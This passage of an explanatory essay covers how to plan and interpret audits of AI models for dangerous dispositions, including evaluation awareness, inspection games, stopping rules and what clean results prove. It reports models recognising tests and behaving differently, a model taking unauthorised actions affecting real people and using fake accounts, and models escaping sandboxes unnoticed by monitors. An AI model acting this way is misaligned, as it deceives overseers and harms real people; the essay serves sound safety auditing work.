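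The auditor should also keep part of the budget for exploration that doesn't start from the list. One way to explore is to use an agent like Anthropic's, which holds hundreds of varied conversations. Another is to read transcripts that look odd for any reason. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts by sorting them by a score for unprompted bizarre behaviour. It is best to do some exploration before reading the results of targeted tests, since both Anthropic's agents and the AuditBench investigators with Petri transcripts stuck too closely to early ideas.

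There is no established rule for how much of the budget to set aside for exploration. On the invented menu with a budget of 10, the three cheaper experiments leave 2 units for it. With a tighter budget, exploration would displace a planned experiment. It would also score badly in a ranking based on the listed hypotheses, so the auditor has to reserve money for it before ranking the experiments.

### Methods that fail on the same models

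AuditBench suggests that even different tools tend to fail on the same models. In the hardest group of models, almost nothing worked better than chat.

Suppose that half of all dangerous models are easy to audit and half are hard, and that each tool finds the dangerous disposition in 90% of the easy models and 20% of the hard ones. Each tool then has an overall hit rate of 55%. If the results of five tools were independent, all five would miss a dangerous model 1.8% of the time. They would actually all miss it 16.4% of the time, because all five can easily miss the same hard model. Ignoring false alarms, an auditor who started with a 10% estimate of danger, got five clean results and assumed independence would report a 0.2% chance of danger instead of the correct 1.8%.

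The auditor can treat "dangerous and easy to detect" and "dangerous and hard to detect" as separate hypotheses, each with its own hit rates. After five clean results, nearly all of the remaining probability of danger is on the second hypothesis. The next experiment should then be the one with the highest hit rate on hard-to-detect dangerous models, even if its average hit rate is lower than that of the tools already used.

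## What changes if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A language model may recognise an experiment from the prompt and behave differently because of it. The hit rate then depends on how obvious the test is. Standard experimental design assumes that being tested doesn't change a subject's behaviour, which is true of wheat in a field trial.

Suppose a dangerous model recognises five in six tests and always behaves well in those. The hit rate of the hypothetical sandbox campaign then falls from 60% to 10%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the expected information gain falls from 0.130 bits to 0.003, but the campaign still uses 10 units of the budget. A positive result raises the probability of the disposition from 10% to only 18%, and a negative result lowers it to 9.5%. An auditor who doesn't know about the change will still report 57% after a positive result and 4.5% after a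 negative one.

Recognizing the test can also raise the false-alarm rate, because a model that would never harm real people might play along with a scenario it thinks is a game. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 30% and the hit rate stays at 60%, the information gain falls to 0.025 bits, and the probability of a real problem after a positive result is again only 18%.

### How often models suspect a test

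AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of models including Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Anthropic's widely available Claude Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

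Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from the company's automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

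The 96% alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. An auditor also needs to know how often it raises the same possibility in ordinary conversations, because if that rate were also 96%, its suspicion wouldn't help identify which conversations were tests.

Auditors also can't assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention one. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability might also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was responding to the original prompt.

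### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would have. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The judge's score is an interpretation of what was happening inside the model. Measuring the effect requires an experiment that changes the suspicion and compares the behaviour.

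*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias. The study takes this as evidence that suspicion of a test hadn't caused the original bias, since the note shouldn't have affected a model that already assumed it was being tested. But the note may also have worked as a hint to be careful, and a placebo note of the same length would help separate the two effects.

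If such a note makes no difference, the auditor learns less. The model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have assumed from the start that it was being tested. The second explanation is a serious possibility for a model that considers whether it is in a test in 96% of runs.

An auditor with access to the model's activations can steer it towards believing that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add certain labels to its code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering its activations towards deployment made the labels less common. The paper also cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that the effect of steering test awareness on safety-relevant behaviour varied in size and direction between models. An auditor therefore can't apply one standard correction to every hit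 rate.

A security incident in 2026 shows how hard the effect is to interpret. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was being tested may therefore have been partly an excuse. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model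 reasons that the situation is simulated.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were trained better or because they knew they were being evaluated. The same doubt applies to the drop in sandbox-breaking that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

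### Why the weaker test gets more weight

An auditor who always runs the experiment that gives the most information per unit of budget is predictable. If misbehaviour can shift to whatever the auditor doesn't test, the game-theoretic solution is to pick experiments at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

Suppose misbehaviour can appear in setting A, where a test catches it 80% of the time, or in setting B, where a test catches it 40% of the time. The auditor has the budget to test only one setting.

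| Chance of testing A | Detection if it appears in A | Detection if it appears in B | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 33% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Testing A one third of the time and B two thirds gives the best guarantee. B gets more weight because its test is weaker. With equal weights, B would be the safer place to misbehave, and the auditor has to test it more often to remove that advantage. With more settings, the auditor makes each probability proportional to one divided by that setting's detection rate $d_i$, and the guarantee is

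$$\frac{1}{1/d_1+1/d_2+\dots+1/d_m}$$

Despite its guarantee, the random plan can catch less misbehaviour when that misbehaviour isn't strategic. If non-strategic misbehaviour is equally likely to appear in either setting, always testing A catches it 40% of the time, while the random plan catches it only 27%. An auditor who expects this kind of misbehaviour should test A whenever the chance that it appears there is above one third.

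Randomising hides which setting the auditor will test, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising the test once it begins, so the auditor still needs tests that are hard to recognise. If recognition cuts both detection rates to a sixth, as in the sandbox campaign, the guarantee falls from 27% to 4.4%.

### When a budget is too small to deter

Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) cites a 2002 handbook chapter on them by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a version in which people claim benefits. Each person has a true type, such as a level of assets, and may report a different one to get a higher payment. The auditor commits in advance either to a probability of checking each kind of claim or to a rule that sets those probabilities based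 on the claims received. A check always exposes a false claim, and the claimant is then penalised. If several outcomes are stable, Das, Yu and Zhang assume the one that is worst for the auditor.

A small budget may fail because each lie is less likely to be checked when more people lie. Suppose a thousand people can each claim \$100 or \$200, only half of them qualify for \$200, and a false claim costs the claimant \$400 if the auditor checks it. The auditor can make 250 checks. If everybody claims \$200, each claim has a 25% chance of a check, so a false claim is worth 200 − 0.25 × 400 = \$100 on average. An honest claim of \$100 pays the same, so nobody has a reason to change. If only the 500 people who qualify claimed \$200, each claim would have a 50% chance of a check, and a false claim would be worth nothing on average.

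For $n$ people, the threshold is

$$B=n\cdot\frac{\text{top payment}-\text{second-highest payment}}{\text{penalty for a false top claim}}$$

Das and colleagues prove that at or below this budget, it is a stable outcome for everybody to claim the top payment, whatever the auditor does. The auditor's best policy is then to use every check on claims for the top payment.

Above the threshold, their algorithm only has to consider simple patterns, in which everybody below some cut-off makes the same false claim and everybody else is honest. It finds the best checking probabilities for each pattern, then keeps the pattern with the best result for the auditor. These probabilities make the tempting false claims about equally attractive, much as the random plan did for A and B. The running time grows with the square of the number of types, so 100 types require only thousands of candidates.

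Tests of AI models aren't as reliable as these checks. If a check exposed a false claim only 60% of the time, the threshold in the example would rise from 250 checks to 417. At 10%, it would rise to 2,500, which is more than the number of claims, so no budget would be enough.

Das and colleagues prove that if an auditor can commit in advance to a checking policy, a higher penalty for misbehaviour never makes the best achievable outcome worse. Without commitment, a higher penalty may only reduce the amount of auditing, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". Suppose a check costs 1 unit and catching misbehaviour is worth 5. If the misbehaviour rate falls below 20%, a check costs more than its expected value, so the auditor stops checking and misbehaviour rises again. The rate settles at 20% whatever the penalty. A company can avoid this by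 funding a fixed number of random checks that it can't cancel after a run of good results.

### Is a language model a strategic agent?

The people in these games know the chance of a check and choose whatever benefits them most. Evidence that language models do this is weak. In AISI's study of 12 scenario features, whether misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, and Mythos 5's invalid justifications don't look like careful calculation. A model can respond to the auditor's policy only if it has some information about that policy, perhaps from published descriptions of audits in its training data. A penalty such as retraining deters a model only if the model prefers to avoid it.

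Assuming the worst case can still be sensible even if the model has never planned anything, because training may have the same effect as planning. If a company trains away whatever its tests catch, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be where the tests are weakest. The developer may also be strategic, since knowing which tests will count gives it a reason to concentrate on those. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an audit as a game in which the auditor moves first and the developer responds.

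*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes games of this kind for several stages of AI development, including evaluation. These games seem more useful for deciding how to spread tests across settings than for predicting what a particular model will do. An auditor who is unsure whether the misbehaviour is strategic could choose most experiments by how much information they are expected to provide, and the rest at random.

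### Which experiments keep their value

Concealment affects the four kinds of intervention differently. Sandbox trials and red-team episodes depend on how the model responds to prompts, so a model that recognises a test can directly affect their results. A fine-tuning probe changes the weights and depends less on the model's cooperation, although some models can resist training. Patching doesn't need the model's cooperation, but if the model behaves well throughout the audit, there is no misbehaviour to trace.

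The table shows how the invented menu might change. The new hit rates are also invented, and the false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Invented experiment | Hit rate before | Hit rate with concealment | Gain per unit of cost before (bits) | Gain per unit of cost with concealment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team batch | 30% | 10% | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Patching sweep | 50% | 30% | 0.028 | 0.004 |
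| Fine-tuning probe | 95% | 80% | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Sandbox campaign | 60% | 10% | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

If the model can tell that it is being tested, the fine-tuning probe moves from third place to first, mainly because the other interventions get much worse. The probe's own decision value also falls, from 0.48 to 0.03, assuming that wrongly releasing a dangerous model is 30 times as bad as wrongly withholding a harmless one.

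Sandbox trials have a further problem if an automated monitor judges them, because the monitor can miss escapes. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, 凤凰网 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. An auditor who relies on such a monitor should measure again how often it catches escapes for each new model.

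More realistic trials can be worth a much higher price. If doubling the cost of the sandbox campaign restored its 60% hit rate, the campaign would yield about 25 times as much information per unit of cost as the version the model recognises. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of an AI company in which the model works as a research assistant. None of the four models they tested could reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from records of real use. But they also report that two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, could tell test scenarios from deployment when prompted. An auditor should therefore check whether the model recognises the exact scenarios they plan to use before paying for the full campaign.

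## When should the auditor stop, and what does a clean result show?

The simplest reason to stop an audit is that the budget has run out. An auditor might have 10 units and run each experiment on the invented menu at most once. After the three experiments that need the fewest units, the auditor has 2 left, which is too few for the sandbox campaign.

An auditor should stop before the budget runs out if no tests they could still run would change the decision. Suppose a wrong release is three times as bad as wrongly withholding a harmless model, so the auditor withholds the model only if the probability of the disposition exceeds 25%. The red-team batch finds nothing, and the probability falls from 10% to 7.4%. The remaining 8 units are enough for both the patching sweep and the fine-tuning probe. A positive sweep alone would raise the probability to 17%, and a positive probe alone would raise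 it to 20%, but two positives would raise it to 39%, so it is too early to stop. If the auditor runs the sweep and it is also clean, the probability falls to 4.7%. Even a positive probe would then raise it only to 14%, so the auditor can stop with 7 units unspent.

### Is the next experiment worth its cost?

An experiment that could change the decision may still use more budget than it is worth. The auditor needs a common unit to compare the budget an experiment uses with its benefit. Suppose spending 100 units of budget is as bad as wrongly withholding one harmless model, which has a loss of 1. Each unit of budget then has a loss of 0.01.

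After the clean red-team batch, running both the sweep and the probe would reduce the expected loss from a wrong decision by 0.049, but they cost 0.06, so running both at once isn't worthwhile. Running the sweep first, and the probe only if the sweep is positive, which happens 22% of the time, gives the same reduction for an average cost of 0.021, but an auditor who considers only the next test would miss this plan.

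Cheng and Huan (2025) prove a general version of this rule in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*. For any given way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop when stopping now is worth at least as much as continuing with the option to stop later. They contrast this with fixed thresholds, such as "stop when the probability falls below 5%". In one of their simulated runs, a fixed threshold ended the work after one experiment and missed larger later rewards. In another, the run never reached the threshold and continued past its best stopping point.

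Looking ahead takes more calculation, but the auditor can sometimes avoid it by working out what a perfect experiment would be worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that stopping is certainly right when even perfect information wouldn't justify the cost. At a probability of 4.7%, a perfect experiment would save 0.047 × 3 = 0.14, or 14 units of budget. The auditor can therefore reject any experiment that costs more than 14 units without estimating its hit rate.

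For tests the auditor can repeat many times, *Selecting Computations* (2012) gives a rougher rule that compares the value of using all the remaining samples on one option with the total cost of those samples.

### Why checking the results early can mislead

An auditor can use these rules to decide when more evidence isn't worth collecting. Stopping a single experiment as soon as its results look good creates a different problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. If they check after every batch, each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run.

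*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) measures the effect of repeated testing with simulated tosses of a fair coin. A standard test for bias, applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, gave at least one false positive in 16.5% of simulations, although each test had an error rate of about 5%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that a false positive becomes almost certain if the number of checks is unlimited.

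Anytime-valid methods solve this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one for each number of tests, such that

$$P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. At that setting, there is a 95% probability that every interval contains $\theta$, so the auditor can stop at any of them. In the coin simulation, an anytime-valid test produced a false finding only 3.1% of the time.

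*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such methods as bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a model fails in fewer than 10% of tests. They start with an imaginary \$1 and multiply their total by 1.05 after every clean test and by 0.55 after every failure. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20 is at most one in 20, whenever the auditor stops. Reaching \$20 is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

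With this bet, the auditor needs 62 clean tests in a row. If they had fixed the number in advance, 29 would have been enough. They need the extra 33 because they are free to check the results after every test.

Reporting the probability of a disposition instead of a confidence interval doesn't automatically avoid the problem. According to the same review, Bayesian comparisons of hypotheses are unaffected by the choice of stopping time only when the prior and the hypotheses meet specific conditions.

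### Certifying claims about a model's internals

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a July 2026 paper by Amir Asiaee, applies these ideas to experiments such as activation patching. The auditor first declares a population of tests by specifying the prompts, the interventions and how often each occurs. Each test gets a score between 0 and 1, such as a patch's recovery score (the share of the behaviour it restores). The aim is to estimate the average score over the whole population.

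The conclusion can depend on which population of interventions the auditor samples from. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The tests replaced some of the units' values with values from another image and checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

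If the auditor fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the margin of error on the average score is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, $n$ is ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.05²), or about 740. If the auditor wants to check after every test, a simple anytime-valid version replaces $\delta$ with a smaller error allowance for each check:

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

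These allowances add up to $\delta$ even over infinitely many checks. Reaching the same margin then takes about 4,170 tests, more than five times as many.

Betting methods adjust to how much the scores vary, so they need far fewer tests when the scores don't vary much. In Asiaee's experiments, they needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple anytime-valid version. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task. Each row is a set of attention heads that the experimenter restored together.

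| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 90%, simple method | Tests to certify at least 90%, betting | Tests to certify at least 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

A claim takes many more tests to certify when it is only just true. For the set of seven heads, certifying 90% recovery took 118 tests, but certifying 95% took 1,545. An auditor can avoid many tests by deciding in advance on the weakest claim that would answer their question. High average recovery doesn't rule out complete failure on a few unusual prompts, which may be the ones that matter in an audit.

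### Concentrating on suspected failures

An auditor who sees a failure will usually want to run more tests like it, which makes the raw failure rate too high. Asiaee's method corrects for this with importance sampling, the reweighting that also helps to estimate rare failure rates. A fraction $1-\alpha$ of the tests still comes from the declared population, $\Pi$, and the rest come from wherever the auditor expects failures, $\tilde q_t$. Each result then gets a weight:

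$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $I_t$ is the intervention in test $t$. The estimate is the average of the weighted scores. The auditor can change the focus after every result, as long as they choose the new focus before seeing the next result.

Suppose suspicious scenarios make up 2% of the declared population, and the auditor sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 and spends all the extra tests on those scenarios. Of 1,000 tests, about 314 are then suspicious. If half of these fail and no others do, the raw failure rate is 15.7%. But each suspicious test has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.314 = 0.064, so the weighted estimate is 157 × 0.064 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, which is the correct rate for the declared population.

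The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, but concentrating on failures doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests needed. One of Asiaee's comparisons measured how many tests it took to certify that two networks agreed at least 90% of the time, when the true figure was about 92%. Random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests, while a sampler that kept shifting towards past failures took 3,800. Random sampling needed fewer tests even when the task was to show that agreement was below 70%, with a median of 88 against 118. Each median comes from only five runs, and failures in these tests were common enough for random sampling to find them easily. An auditor should probably use random sampling to certify good behaviour and reserve concentrated sampling for rare failures.

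An auditor who tests many components and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the allowed error among the components. With 50 heads, each head is allowed an error of 0.1% instead of 5%, and reaching a margin of 5 points takes about 1,520 tests per head instead of 740.

### What finding nothing proves

If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of independent episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly

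$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no one in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. By the exact calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean episodes, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. If a sandbox episode lasts ten minutes, 30,000 episodes take 208 days, though the auditor can run many in parallel. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

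A clean result is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In Kaur's example of 520 clean prompts, the result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

The rule also requires independent episodes. Suppose the 520 prompts come from templates, with 25 variants of each, and the correlation between results from the same template is 0.1. The prompts then count as only about 150 independent prompts under Kaur's correction, and the limit rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%. If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one independent trial.

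The upper limit on an evaluator's false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation methods, an evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component once for each condition it was tested under gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, although the evaluator saw no new components. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and uses the 54 cases only as description.

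Even a perfect set of independent episodes covers only the situations the auditor sampled. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date could pass 30,000 episodes set before that date. If the model recognised the episodes as tests, the results show only how it behaves when it recognises a test.

An active search for weaknesses covers more than random sampling does, but a clean result is harder to interpret. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) separate two claims an auditor might test in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The first is that the model has no substantial group of inputs on which it performs badly. The second is that this auditor's search will find such a group within a declared budget. The auditor can reject the first claim, and fail the model, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully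 reject the second claim, and pass the model, before the search has used its declared budget.

A model may also pass such an audit because the search was weak. In simulations with a planted weakness, the faulty model often passed when the search strategy was fixed in advance, though an auditor who knew where to look could expose the weakness with as few as 15 to 25 observations. So an auditor who stops early because no experiment within the budget could change the decision should not report that the model passed a full search.

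### Adding up clean results

Suppose the patching sweep, the red-team batch and the fine-tuning probe on the invented menu all come back clean. If their results are independent given the truth, the auditor multiplies the odds of the disposition by the ratio of each experiment's miss rate to its correct-negative rate:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.50}{0.80}\times\frac{0.70}{0.98}\times\frac{0.05}{0.70}\approx 0.0035$$

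A clean result lowers the probability of the disposition from 10% to 0.35%, but only to 6.3% if the true hit rates are half those assumed. At a cost ratio of 30, the release threshold is 3.2%, so overestimating the hit rates this much would reverse the decision.

Most of the reassurance comes from the fine-tuning probe. If only its hit rate is half the assumed figure, the probability is 3.6%. If the other two hit rates are halved instead, it is 0.64%. At this cost ratio, releasing the model is justified only if the probe's true hit rate is above 53%, assuming the other rates are right. An auditor who doesn't trust their estimate of the hit rate can still report this break-even figure.

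The results may not be independent either. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, uses Maurice Fréchet's limits for such cases. The chance that several things all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. So the chance that all three experiments miss a dangerous model is at most 5%, compared with 1.75% if they are independent. A similar limit shows that a harmless model passes all three at least 48% of the time.

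| Invented case, after three clean results | Probability of the disposition |
|---|---|
| Assumed hit rates, independent results | 0.35% |
| Assumed hit rates, worst possible dependence | 1.1% |
| Half the assumed hit rates, independent results | 6.3% |
| Half the assumed hit rates, worst possible dependence | 10.8% |

In this example, wrong hit rates cause larger errors than dependence does, because the probe's assumed hit rate is so high that few dangerous models would pass the probe. In the last case, the auditor is slightly more worried after three clean results than before.

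### What the audit report should disclose

To judge a clean result, a reader needs to know why the auditor stopped. The audit at the start of this section ended with a probability of 4.7%, and its report could include the following record.

| Invented experiment | Cost | Assumed hit rate and false-alarm rate | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team batch | 2 | 30%, 2% | Ran it and found nothing |
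| Patching sweep | 1 | 50%, 20% | Ran it and found nothing |
| Fine-tuning probe | 5 | 95%, 30% | Rejected it because a positive result could not raise the probability above 25% |
| Sandbox campaign | 10 | 60%, 5% | Rejected it because only 7 units remained |

The report should give the 10% prior and the cost ratio of 3 as well as the two clean experiments, so that a regulator who thinks the ratio should be 30 can see that the auditor stopped too soon. At that ratio, 4.7% is too high for release, but the budget would have covered a fine-tuning probe, and a clean result from it would have lowered the figure to 0.35%.

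The auditor should name the models used to measure each assumed hit rate and give at least an upper limit for each false-alarm rate. Kaur recommends reporting both, along with the exact number of tests, the number of failures and the unit of counting. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why the unit matters. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can therefore estimate how often a prompt leads to such a response, but not what share of all responses were that harmful.

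Such gaps are common. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of tests. None of the documents described how much the tests depended on each other.

The stopping rule should include the planned number of tests, how often the auditor checks the results, and whether the intervals allow for those checks. For patching and similar experiments, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds to this list the declared population, the score, any reweighting, and any correction for testing many components. The auditor should fix as much of this as possible before starting, so nobody can choose a favourable population or threshold afterwards.

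The report should also identify what the auditor tested, including the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its safeguards. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If a company later gives the model access to email, the auditor would know which clean results no longer apply and which experiments to repeat. Nobody has tested whether this record-keeping leads to better decisions.
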